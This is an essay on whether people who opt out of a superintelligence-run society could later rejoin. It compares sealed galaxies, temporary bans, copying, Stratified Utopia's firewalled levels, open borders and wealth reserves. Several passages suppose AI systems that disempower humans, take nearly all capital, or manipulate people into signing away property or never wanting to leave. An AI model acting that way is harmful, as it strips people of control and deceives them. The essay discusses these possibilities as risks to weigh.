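# Rejoining a world transformed by superintelligence after opting out

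## What opting out and rejoining would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. If people build it and let it run or steer their courts, medicine and economy, they will create a new kind of society, called an AI order here. Some people will probably decline to live in it, and others will live in it but refuse part of what it offers. Either choice is an opt-out. Some of these people may later change their minds, and some of their children may want what their parents refused. A returner is anyone who asks to join after a time outside, including someone who was raised outside and has never seen the inside. A guarantee of return is a standing commitment to admit returners on stated terms.

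No society today is organized around superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at the major AI companies, including his own. But people still make the laws and decide who may live where. Any account of returning therefore relies on proposals and on the experience of human institutions that have had to take people back.

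### An AI that acts on idealized values

It is less obvious why anyone would leave a superintelligence that worked than why they would leave a badly built one, if they had anywhere to go. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave an early account of what "working" might mean. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition.

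The proposal applies the same idea to humankind. A superintelligent AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on these idealized values where they agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused wish of 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point from which humanity could choose a quite different system, and he called the essay obsolete in its own text. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main problems, that such an AI would be very difficult to build and that human values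 may not converge.

Even if both problems were solved, some people would still object because of what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a person's idealized values to that person. At a short distance, Fred learns where the diamond is and agrees at once. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. An AI that acts on anything beyond the short distance will do things that living people do not want, in the everyday sense of wanting. Yudkowsky argues that something in even a good future will horrify us, because things will have got better. He gives the example of an American from 1800 seeing the America of 2000, when even most abolitionists of the earlier period would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He returns to the point in *Eutopia is Scary*,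 where he says the shock is worst for people who drop into the future without adapting to it slowly, which is what a returner would do.

The AI would also not try to persuade the objectors. Yudkowsky guesses that people would be harmed if such a system argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, since they need to work out their own philosophies. It would also act for humankind as a whole. He rejects, as a starting point, an AI that gives each person their own idealized wish, because a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate wishes could never rewrite the rules that govern how those wishes interact. Under the collective design, a majority's idealized values might override a minority's, and when a questioner objects to this coercion, Yudkowsky concedes that the design does not rule it out. One safeguard he considers is a "Last Judge",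 a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no, and who could therefore stop the project for everyone but could not let one dissenter out of it.

Any guarantee of return faces a practical difficulty because people's stated wishes can differ from their idealized ones, meaning what they would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky thinks that among humans, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees has settled the matter. A guarantee on that model depends on what a person asks for. If it depended on idealized wishes instead, the AI order could refuse someone who sincerely asks to come in because a wiser version of her would stay out, or it could bring in someone who never asked. Neither the applicant nor an outside inspector would have much hope of checking such a finding, so an enforceable guarantee has to start from the person's request.

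### What people refuse, and who decides

How much a person will have missed depends on what she refuses. She might refuse enhancement, which means changes to body or mind that raise abilities or lifespan beyond what is now normal for humans. She could still live next door to people who accept it, take her disputes to an AI-run court and read the news. Or she might accept a treatment for ageing but refuse the court. Refusing contact and information goes furthest, because she then also gives up the means of learning what she is refusing. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who drive visitors away, come closest to this today.

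It also matters who decided to opt out. An AI order could reasonably hold an adult to some of the consequences of her own informed choice. It would have weaker grounds for doing so to someone who followed a rule her church set for all its members, and hardly any for someone whose parents opted out before he was born.

Real refusals are messier than this. The Amish, Christian communities in North America, have lived for generations beside an advanced society while refusing much of its technology, and they keep revising what they refuse. Erik German (2026) reports in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* that the United States has about 2,600 Amish churches, each of which makes its own decisions about hardware and software. One Old Order congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, bans smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and religiously filtered internet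 access. Daniel Wengerd, a minister there, used a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who was amused but not fooled. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, aged 21, whose church also bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's toll-free number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer.

The Amish who use AI are early adopters. Marcus Yoder, a historian at a local heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have access to the web and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. That is at most 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Futurism's *Amish Romance* reports that they go online through Christian filtering services and almost entirely at work.

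Such arrangements come from a habit of asking what a technology would do to family, community and spiritual life, and then experimenting, as Prospect describes church elders doing. Ems gives an example in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, which draws on three years of research among the Amish. Roughly 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed a way to phone while they were away. Several ministers feared that mobile phones would bring private affairs and pornography. The compromise was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that links it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, it cannot send texts, and the rest of the crew can hear the call.

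Such compromises do not settle the argument. Ems often met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules. Allen Hoover has offered text-only computers to Amish and traditional Mennonite businesses for 21 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026) shows that believers still disagree over whether the machines do too much or too little. Amish people in Iowa used to complain that their Indiana cousins could get around quickly by bicycle while they choked on gravel dust in their buggies, but News From The States' *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies* reports that Iowa now has e-bikes too.

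An Amish furniture maker can thus try one device at a time and give up those that do harm, and because he deals with outside customers all his life, he knows roughly how their world works. People who opted out of an AI order might treat its medicines or tutors the same way, and those who did would find it easier to rejoin. The comparison is weakest for enhancement, because a church can restrict a chatbot to the workshop, but a person can't put aside an altered memory at the end of the day. The Amish also live among people whose minds and lifespans are much like their own, and under a government that counts them as citizens throughout.

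### How the two societies would drift apart

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people leave the AI order together in year 0. One of them, Ana, is 30. In year 8 she has a son, who grows up outside. In year 30 both ask to join, Ana at 60 and her son at 22.

By then the people inside may have different abilities. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve within five to ten years if things go well, Amodei foresees much longer lives and thinks it is probably possible to improve human cognition across the board. Ana could be old in a place where hardly anyone else is. If ordinary work or even conversation assumes an enhanced memory, she might have every legal right but be unable to use most of them. If some enhancement works only when it begins in childhood, her son has missed it too. Yet the gap in abilities may be the easiest to close, because the AI that created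 it could also treat and teach late arrivals. Whether that would work depends on facts about 60-year-old brains that nobody knows yet.

Institutions could shut Ana out without anyone intending it. Amodei imagines AI systems that assist judges, watch for violations of basic rights and help citizens claim the public services they are legally entitled to. These systems would need to know who the citizens are. Ana's papers come from an authority that may no longer exist, her file stops thirty years ago, and her son has no file at all. There may be no office that can admit them and no legal category that fits them. The society's customs will have changed too, perhaps in ways that repel her.

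The third obstacle is that the AI order may have divided up its resources while she was away. Amodei thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. He mentions two possible replacements, a large universal basic income or AI systems that hand out resources to humans. People would then live on allotted shares. Ana could not work her way in, as immigrants today often can, so she would need a share of what other people regard as theirs or of resources the AI order had kept in reserve.

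Growth makes the difference in wealth enormous. Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 percent a year. He does not extend it over thirty years, and it may well be impossible to sustain, but thirty years at that rate would multiply output inside by about 237, while 2 percent growth outside would multiply it by only 1.8. With steady populations, someone inside who began as Ana's equal would end up about 130 times richer than she is. Supporting her at her year 0 standard of living would cost less than half a percent of an average share inside, so the obstacle to her rejoining would be a division of property that nobody is willing to reopen.

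### Whether opting out will fade away

Amodei worries that people in rich and poor countries alike will turn down the benefits of AI, much as some now turn down vaccines. He calls this "the opt-out problem". He fears a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions and so fall further behind, perhaps until they form a "dystopian underclass". He does not think it ethical to coerce them, so they would have to be persuaded, and he hopes that better public understanding of science, perhaps aided by AI, will help.

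He also suspects that opting out will "peter out over time". He argues that most individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, despite vocal movements against technology, and that technologies that do stall, such as nuclear power, stall because of collective political decisions. But he admits that people who are behind, among whom he includes the developing world, "won't fully catch up, at least not in the first few years".

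The Amish partly bear this out. They have adopted phones, e-bikes and now chatbots, but their communities are growing rapidly and passed 400,000 people in 2024, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia. Amodei's evidence concerns adopting tools, which is different from joining a society. His feedback loop also starts with people who make bad decisions, whereas Amish churches seem to deliberate about new devices much more than most smartphone buyers did. Even so, Ems notes that Amish children receive relatively little formal education and that medicine is limited. The loop could also occur among careful people if each refusal left them less equipped to judge the next offer. Ana's three decades outside also extend well beyond Amodei's forecast, which covers a decade at most.

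Others think that people who want an ordinary life, in a biological body on the physical Earth, have a moral right to it, so they don't see lasting opt-outs as a problem to be solved. On this view, pressing the benefits of advanced AI on these people would be wrong for the same reason that it would be wrong to drop smartphones on North Sentinel Island. Amodei relies on persuasion because he rules out force, but a right to normalcy would limit persuasion too. That limit has some justification, since a superintelligent persuader might largely override a person's original choice. *Stratified Utopia* sketches one arrangement that could honour the right, with resources near Earth reserved for ordinary values and distant galaxies for more exotic ones. However, someone who chose an ordinary life and later changed her mind would have her share near Earth, while the resources set aside for her new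 values would be in distant galaxies.

The right is hard to define. Economic growth of 2 percent a year is normal, but after three centuries it would make an economy about 380 times larger, which would not be normal. Keeping people as they are, like an exhibit, is also somewhat undignified. The most important objection for return is that the right belongs to individuals, not cultures. A young islander on North Sentinel who would rather live elsewhere has no realistic way to leave, and hardly any way to learn that living elsewhere is possible.

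Ana's son could be in the same position. If the AI order lets no news reach the settlement, out of respect for his mother's wishes, he will not know at 22 that there is anything to ask for. But if it tries to win him over from childhood, it undoes the life she left to secure. He can use a guarantee of return only if the two societies have some contact, and a right to normalcy, taken seriously, limits how much.

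## Choosing how separate the two societies will be

People who want to live without superintelligence need a border, and the kind of border largely determines what happens to anyone who changes her mind. At one extreme, neither people nor information can pass between the two societies. At the other, people who opt out live beside the AI society, as the Amish live beside other Americans, and can cross over whenever they like. Three recent proposals fall at different points on this range. They are meant to protect different ways of life, but only one includes much about people who want to switch from one to another.

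### A sealed galaxy

The strictest proposal is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, which was online by February 2026. "Fooming" is an AI's rapid improvement of itself to far beyond human ability, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The author, who writes on the forum LessWrong as kh, asks anyone who starts this process to make sure that every person now alive can choose to live in a world without AGI.

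That world would be a whole galaxy. A person who chose it would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with working versions of today's institutions, although many of the people who used to run them might have stayed behind. Nothing elsewhere in the universe could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could not see out. AI would remain there only to enforce the ban on AI, and it would have to be extremely capable to stay ahead of the inhabitants' own abilities forever. The rest of the universe would not intervene even if the inhabitants turned fascist, ran a vast torture operation, or were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens.

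This rules out return. A returner has to know that there is somewhere to go, get her request to someone who can grant it, and then travel, and the seal blocks all three steps. The enforcing AI is already in the galaxy and could presumably pass on a message, but admitting even one person would be an influence from outside. Her neighbours would notice that she had gone. They would then know that the AI order still existed and answered requests, and they would raise their children and plan their medical care with that in mind. Her return would take from everyone else part of what they came for. In kh's view, even benign AI, if it is capable enough, could easily break people's sense of what matters to them. Someone who shares that fear would consider even a standing offer of admission too much contact.

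Keeping the two societies separate harms people who turn out to have chosen wrongly. To limit AI's influence on the decision, kh would ideally ask the person as she was before AGI existed. That protects her from manipulation, but she then makes a permanent choice before seeing any of what she is refusing.

The proposal for an AGI-free galaxy is mostly a test for people more hopeful than its author, not a forecast. The author expects a self-improving AI to leave humans dead or powerless by default, and agrees with critics that aiming for such a galaxy would hardly change the odds. But people who think a self-improving AI would go well should be able to believe that it would protect one galaxy for trillions of years. A commenter objected that humanity might lose its unity by splitting into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person wanted. This commenter wanted people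 to have a buffer against AI and still have other humans around, which is much closer to what a returner needs.

The proposal includes one partial way back. The AIs might maintain a system through which the inhabitants could jointly request new services, so the galaxy could get better medicine without anyone leaving it. But because the request has to be joint, a woman who wanted treatment could not get it if most people refused. If most people asked for AI doctors, those who had come to avoid them would have to live among them.

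### Bans that expire

The ban could also last for only 100 or 1,000 years. kh gives two reasons to consider this. People might want AI in human life eventually, after much more thought and when humanity is better at making decisions. A temporary ban is also easier to define, because the rules on mind uploads, or on brain implants that gradually take over most of a person's thinking, would only have to work for a century, say, instead of forever.

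An expiry date gives the community a second chance but does little for the people who leave, almost all of whom would be dead before even a 100-year ban ended. Ana would be 130 by then, and her son would be 92. If each generation took about 30 years, her great-grandchildren would be in their early thirties, the first in the family to reach the end of the ban with most of their adult lives ahead of them. A 1,000-year ban would outlast more than thirty generations.

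Ending the ban might not reunite the two societies either. If the galaxy had lost contact with the rest of the universe, its inhabitants could build their own AI and create a second AI order, but they could not join the first. And people who were happy without AI would lose the ban along with everyone else. *Stratified Utopia* raises this objection to any plan that gives ordinary human life the first million years and hands the universe to other purposes afterwards, because people would eventually be told that their time was over. A century-long ban has the same problem on a smaller scale. The obvious fix is to let each person decide when the ban ends for them, which amounts to an individual guarantee of return with a very long waiting period.

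### Copying people

Another of kh's variants would let each person branch into two copies, one of whom moves to the AGI-free galaxy while the other stays behind. This assumes a technology that can duplicate a person and her memories. If it worked, nobody would have to choose between the two lives. The day before the procedure, Ana could look forward to both and would have less reason to fear choosing wrongly.

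By year 30 the copy would help Ana much less. The Ana outside, now 60, asks to join, and the AI order replies that Ana has been inside all along. But the two women have lived apart for thirty years, and the one inside has different friends, perhaps a much younger body, and is not the mother of a 22-year-old. The Ana who is asking gets no more from her copy's good life than she would from a twin sister's. Some philosophers hold that what matters in survival is that someone continues one's memories and character, and on that view Ana lost little by leaving. Even so, she is asking about the years she has left, and her copy cannot live those for her. Copying at departure reduces what a person loses by leaving, but it does not satisfy a later wish to return, and it gives the AI order an excuse to refuse.

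The copy inside could help Ana by maintaining her citizenship, vouching for her and teaching her how things work. But she could also be a rival if the AI order allotted one share of resources to each original person and the copy had been living on Ana's. Some people would refuse to be copied. A man who leaves because he thinks life under superintelligence is degrading will not want to subject a copy of himself to it.

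Copying at the time of the request works better. If a machine copies Ana at 60 and the copy wakes up inside, the copy remembers asking to join and has got her wish. The Ana who remains in the settlement also remembers asking, but nothing has changed for her. An ordinary move would not have left a disappointed Ana behind, so copying makes sense mainly for someone who wants to go but does not want to desert her family. In a comment below *Stratified Utopia*, its author imagines a much larger version, in which everyone stays on Earth and also has millions of copies in space. People might then agree to keep their earthbound copies as traditional humans, since the agreement would bind only a tiny fraction of each person. But an earthbound copy who grew tired of that life would be in the same position as the Ana who stayed in the settlement.

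### Levels, firewalls and admission at death

*Stratified Utopia* (Cleo Nardo, October 2025) sorts ways of living into ten levels, with the stranger ones farther from Earth. Level 0 is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. People still drive to school and work at ordinary jobs. Level 1 has better institutions, at Level 2 people live for centuries, and Level 3 adds material abundance. At Level 4 people can redesign their biological bodies, and at Level 5 they can have mechanical ones. Level 6 is a computer simulation whose inhabitants still have a recognizably human psychology.

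Beyond that, it is hard to say what joining would mean. The minds at Level 7 pursue things that humans care about, such as scientific discovery, but are not human in any meaningful sense. Level 8 consists of beings whose welfare has been optimized, and who may not be able to act at all. Level 9 is matter arranged to satisfy our idealized values, and it may contain no one who can feel anything.

The lower levels could help a returner by breaking the journey into steps. Ana at 60 might want only the longer life of Level 2, not a mechanical body. When a commenter asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, Nardo called that a plausible bargain, but thought it might be unnecessary if people with ordinary values didn't mind immortal neighbours.

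However, the scheme also has firewalls, which stop information from flowing from higher levels to lower ones. Nardo wants them partly because people who chose an ordinary life do not want to live in a science-fiction story, and partly because everyday concerns might feel trivial beside galaxy-scale engineering. Firewalls would also stop outsiders from changing people's values through arguments, offers of trade or news of their existence. As a result, someone at Level 0 doesn't know that Level 2 exists and so cannot ask to go there. Ana grew up before the border existed, so to keep the firewall intact, she and the other settlers would have to give up some of their memories or agree never to tell their children what they knew.

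Nardo accepts that this is unjust. By most standards of welfare, people at the lower levels have worse lives for the sake of values such as tradition and freedom. The proposed remedy is "uplifting", in which someone at Levels 0 to 6 who dies moves to a higher level if she would endorse this on reflection. She could move physically to one of Levels 1 to 5, or as an upload to Level 6 or 7. Someone who believes that death should be final stays dead. Alternatively, the system could copy people at several points in their lives, leaving one copy where it was and moving the other up.

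Uplifting at death would give many people something they would have wanted, and it is the only one of these schemes in which death does not end a person's chance of joining. It still falls short of rejoining, because nobody asks to come in. An AI decides by working out the dead person's idealized values, which nobody else can check. A person also cannot enter at 40, when she might have wanted to raise a family or start a career inside. Her relatives see an ordinary death and cannot tell whether the promise was kept. The secrecy would be hard to give up, because anyone who learned that death was the way in would have a reason to hasten it.

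Part of this is easy to fix. Ana knows about the AI order when she leaves, so she could sign an instruction at the border, like an organ donor card, that says whether to bring her in if she dies outside. She could change it later if the settlement had a way to do so. Her admission would then depend on her own request. Her son could not sign an instruction like this unless somebody told him what it was for.

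Nardo estimates the likelihood of a stratified utopia at about 5 percent, though a later comment says "maybe 5-10%". The 5 percent comes from multiplying four rough estimates: 75 percent that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 percent that ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place, 45 percent that they still want different things by then, and 30 percent that the division lasts. One reader complained that the essay starts from an appealing future and works backwards to arguments for it, and Nardo called this a fair critique. The estimate that matters most for return is the lowest one, that the division lasts. A promise to admit people when they die can be kept only if the division lasts at least as long as they do, and their descendants need it to last much longer.

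### How open a border can be

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) treats movement between societies as a goal in its own right. It builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that the best society would be a framework containing many different utopias, and it describes such a framework with two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its identity as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its boundary.

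Cultures can be weak or strong and borders open or closed, which gives four outcomes. If cultures are weak and borders are open, one culture replaces the rest. If cultures are weak and borders are closed, communities lose what made them distinct and have nobody to learn from, so they stagnate. Strong cultures with closed borders produce what Ramsahoye calls "meta-dystopian enclosure", a world of sealed communities that nobody can leave. Ramsahoye prefers strong cultures with open borders, although the article also describes those borders as only partly open, so that they can keep out a hostile culture.

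Enclosure is the outcome most relevant to return. Ramsahoye objects to it even in the lucky case where every community is good and everybody starts in the one they want, because nobody can move later. Ana has the same complaint in year 30. She would now prefer to live somewhere else, though she does not say that the settlement is bad or that anyone tricked her into joining.

Aaron Aggarwal explains why enclosure is hard to avoid. A community that fears being swamped can close its borders, filter its information and control what its members encounter from outside. These measures also trap its members, suppress dissent and stop the community learning from outside about its own mistakes. But removing them exposes it to takeover again. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem. A central authority could impose the barriers, or communities could each adopt them under pressure from their rivals.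 A workable middle ground depends on whether defences can be selective rather than total, which Aggarwal leaves as an open empirical question about a world with AGI.

The problem looks somewhat easier for returners, because a border can block some things and let others through. A settlement could turn away broadcasts, salesmen and visiting AI systems and still let anyone walk out. The only information it would need to let in is that people may leave and how to ask. The Amish black-box phone, which allows calls but not texts, is a small example of a selective barrier. Ramsahoye notes that a state worried about foreign influence might refuse all migrants. A superintelligent society has little reason for that worry, since a few thousand settlers are unlikely to overturn its culture.

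The settlement has more to lose, and open exit could end it even without an attack. If births balanced deaths and 3 percent of the people in Ana's settlement of 10,000 left each year, only about 4,000 would remain in year 30. Schools and workshops would close, giving others a reason to leave. Those who stayed would lose the life they had opted out to secure, and they might reasonably ask for limits on recruitment by the AI order. Limits on leaving are much harder to justify, because they would make some people live in the settlement for the benefit of others. Ramsahoye's design criteria include legal protection for exit and entry, and a way for dissatisfied groups to found new communities. The remaining settlers might use the second provision to combine with the remnants of other settlements.

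An open border can also be a formality. Ramsahoye considers states that use AI to design their members' minds so that no member ever wants to leave. Such a state would not need to close its border, and the fact that nobody had ever applied to leave would prove very little.

### Death and distance

A border agreement can in principle be renegotiated, but that won't help anyone who has already died, unless the AI order can revive the dead. People who refuse treatment for ageing therefore have less time to change their minds. kh considers letting AIs make death largely optional in the AGI-free galaxy, by preventing it or by reviving people, either there or somewhere else with no contact. If AIs prevented death, Ana could live to see the end of a 100-year ban. But she would then depend on the kind of technology she left to avoid, and kh finds it "scary" to let AIs do so much.

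Distance sets the other limit. Gravity holds our galaxy and 54 others together in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now at most 16.5 billion light years away. A traveller who intends to return could go only about half as far, to places now 8.2 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are within range of a one-way trip, but only about 2 billion are within range of a round trip. At a tenth of the speed of light, the distances shrink to a tenth and the number of galaxies to about a thousandth, which leaves roughly 2 million for a round trip.

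These limits tighten very slowly, with about three galaxies a year passing out of one-way reach. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20 percent, and 10 billion years about 80 percent. After some 150 billion years, nobody in the Local Group could reach anything outside it. All this assumes that dark energy, which drives the expansion, stays constant. Ord notes that current evidence fits that assumption but does not rule out alternatives, some of which would remove the finite limit.

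The expansion of the universe would never stop anyone from returning within the Local Group, so it matters mainly to a designer who uses it on purpose. kh suggests making the seal physical by sending settlers in cryosleep, a frozen state, to a galaxy so remote that no outside activity could ever be seen from it. On Ord's numbers, settlers bound for a galaxy beyond the round-trip limit would pass the point of no return while asleep. They might still have neighbours if the AI order kept spreading. To be out of reach of every other group of galaxies, they would have to sleep for about 150 billion years, nearly eleven times the present age of the universe, though the smallest stars would still be burning when they woke.

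Much shorter distances cause trouble for a returner by adding delay. Suppose Ana's settlement circles a star 20 light years from the AI order. The news she has in year 30 left the AI order in year 10. If she sets off at once at close to the speed of light, she arrives in year 50, in a society forty years on from the one she decided to join. Cryosleep could spare her the ageing, but she would still have forty years to catch up on. Neighbouring groups of galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so the same delay between them would be millions of years.

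### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | Can someone return? | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently sealed galaxy | A human history free of outside influence | No | The choice is final at departure |
| Ban of 100 or 1,000 years | Time to develop and think without AI | Only as a community, and only if contact is still possible | No one can return before the ban ends, by which time the founders have probably died |
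| One copy leaves and one stays | The chance to begin both lives | Not the copy who left, if the galaxy is sealed | The choice is final at copying |
| Firewalled levels, with uplifting at death | Ordinary life without knowledge of the alternatives | Some people are moved, but not at their own request | Admission comes only at death |
| Firewalled levels, with copying during life | Ordinary life, and families that stay together | A new copy moves up and the person stays | Until death |
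| Nearby settlement with filtered information and open exit | A distinct way of life, at some risk of losing members | Yes, on request | Until death, or until the settlement moves too far away |

Only the last of these designs would let Ana apply in year 30 and arrive as herself, together with her son. Under uplifting, if both of them lived to 85, she would enter in year 55 and he in year 93, and he would believe she was gone for the 38 years in between.

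The order in which people try the designs also matters. People can move from a nearby settlement to a sealed galaxy later, but they cannot count on being able to move back. This is a good reason to start nearby, and there is plenty of time to do so. If the 10,000 settlers spent a century close to the AI order before deciding whether to seal themselves off, about 300 of 20 billion galaxies would move out of reach. Those who fear AI's influence most would lose by waiting, because after years within reach of the AI order they might no longer want to leave it.

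## Setting aside resources for people who may return

A returner who is allowed in also needs something to live on. If few people inside can earn a living by working, and the AI order has already divided its resources, she will depend on what it has kept for her. A reserve is a stock of resources that the AI order holds back or invests for people who have opted out. Its value to them depends mostly on how fast it grows compared with the surrounding economy.

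### How absence erodes a claim

Suppose total wealth in the AI order grows at a yearly rate g, and a returner's holdings there grow at a rate h. After T years, her share of the total is her starting share multiplied by

((1 + h) / (1 + g))^T

Ana leaves some savings behind in year 0 and asks to join in year 30. If total wealth grows by 30 percent a year, it will be about 2,600 times larger by then. If her savings don't grow, their share of total wealth will be about 1/2,600 of what it was at the start. If they earn 25 percent a year, they will grow about 800-fold but still lose more than two thirds of their share. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast such an economy would grow or for how long.

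| Yearly growth of holdings, when total wealth grows 30% | Size after 30 years | Part of starting share left after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unchanged | 0.04% | Almost nothing |
| 20% | 237 times larger | 9% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 808 times larger | 31% | 2% |
| 27% | 1,300 times larger | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 2,620 times larger | 100% | 100% |

Slow growth does more damage to Ana's share of the economy than a late start. If the economy grew 30 percent a year and her savings sat idle for one year before growing at the same rate, she would lose 23 percent of her share once and no more after that. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a one-year delay would be decisive between factions that could build self-replicating industry. It would not be decisive at 30 percent growth, but if the economy doubled every month, a year's delay would leave the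 latecomer with 1/4,096 as much as rivals who started with the same amount.

A relative disadvantage means having less than other people, while an absolute one means having less than one needs or used to have. Someone can have the first without the second. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China manage AI together. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the United States would have an economy nine times larger after ten years and could crush China. China would still have become about 1,000 times richer.

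For food, housing and most medicine, Ana should care about how much she has in absolute terms. Her relative position matters for things in fixed supply, such as a house on a particular beach or influence over the law, because richer people can outbid her. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply to the same scenario's account of dividing up space, adds length of life to that list. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy eventually limits how long anyone can live. Someone with one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. That is a serious complaint over billions of years, but the extra century Ana would welcome at 60 would take a tiny fraction of either estate.

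### Whether starting capital fixes everyone's place

A small share would matter less if Ana could build it up again. Whether she could depends on what happens to capital (factories, data centres, software and the money that pays for them) once AI can do people's work.

Those who expect people's positions to freeze point out how hard it is to buy talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and was richer for most of its history, but SpaceX is now far ahead. An investor who could copy the best AI engineer would not have that problem. People without capital would lose the main way they now get ahead, and governments would have less reason to look after citizens who were no longer needed as workers or soldiers. A basic income might keep everyone comfortable, but hardly anyone could change their position.

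*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution, war or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, this no longer happens. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started rich, saved the most and invested for long-run growth, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never recover.

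What people own when they leave would therefore matter a great deal. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is less likely than almost any other asset to gain from automation. The wealthiest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. If Ana sold her shares to buy a farmhouse in the settlement, she would be close to the top row of the table. Her neighbours would also find it hard to catch up as a group. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining underused labour with imported machines, and Trammell and Patel expect that route to close when machines can run without the labour.

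In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds a rise in capital's share of income plausible but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. For labour's share to vanish, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, or the return on capital would have to stay high enough to reward more saving no matter how much capital already existed. A shortage of land or energy could lower that return. Rapid progress could too, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss.

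If he is right, jobs will still pay wages, and a returner will have some way to earn. But his argument is strongest for the transition, and Ana may well miss it entirely. We also can't infer much from an average wage about what employers would pay a 60-year-old whose skills were thirty years out of date.

Alexander accepts that inequality may be permanent but thinks well-off people in Silicon Valley worry about it too much. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he notes that Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the reader's worst case would be a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He makes the argument more seriously in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if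 1 percent of wealth reached them through charity or government. After a million-fold expansion, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

This argument is persuasive about absolute wealth, at least for people who stay. But someone who leaves because she objects to superintelligence may not want her $25,000 invested in it. Charity and welfare mostly go to people whom donors and officials know about, so a settler who has been out of sight for thirty years needs a promise that names her.

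### Whether ownership would last

All of this assumes that property rights will still be respected. *On owning galaxies* argues that they won't be, because they depend on force and a superintelligence would have more of it than any government. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could find a way to get people to sign everything away. In remarks that appear in *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky likewise says that asserting legal ownership to such an AI would be like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital, since they would understand new kinds of investment before people did.

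In a reply to *On owning galaxies*, Alexander describes a middle possibility, where an AI follows its developer's published rules, which would probably require it to obey national law. The new economy would then grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace it.

A hostile AI would make return pointless. A benevolent one might look after Ana very well but ignore her old title deeds, since it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. She is therefore safer with a promise about what she will receive than with ownership of particular assets. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, every citizen receives a dividend that is tied to the supply of computing power and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If Ana had a right to the same dividend as everyone else from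 the day she came back, she would lose thirty years of payments, but growth could not erode her claim. But people inside could vote to exclude returners while she was away.

An income also would not give her any influence over what happens to the solar system or the galaxies. She needs a stock of resources for that, which the AI order could hold for her as a fixed block, an invested trust, or a recallable loan to people inside.

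### A fixed block

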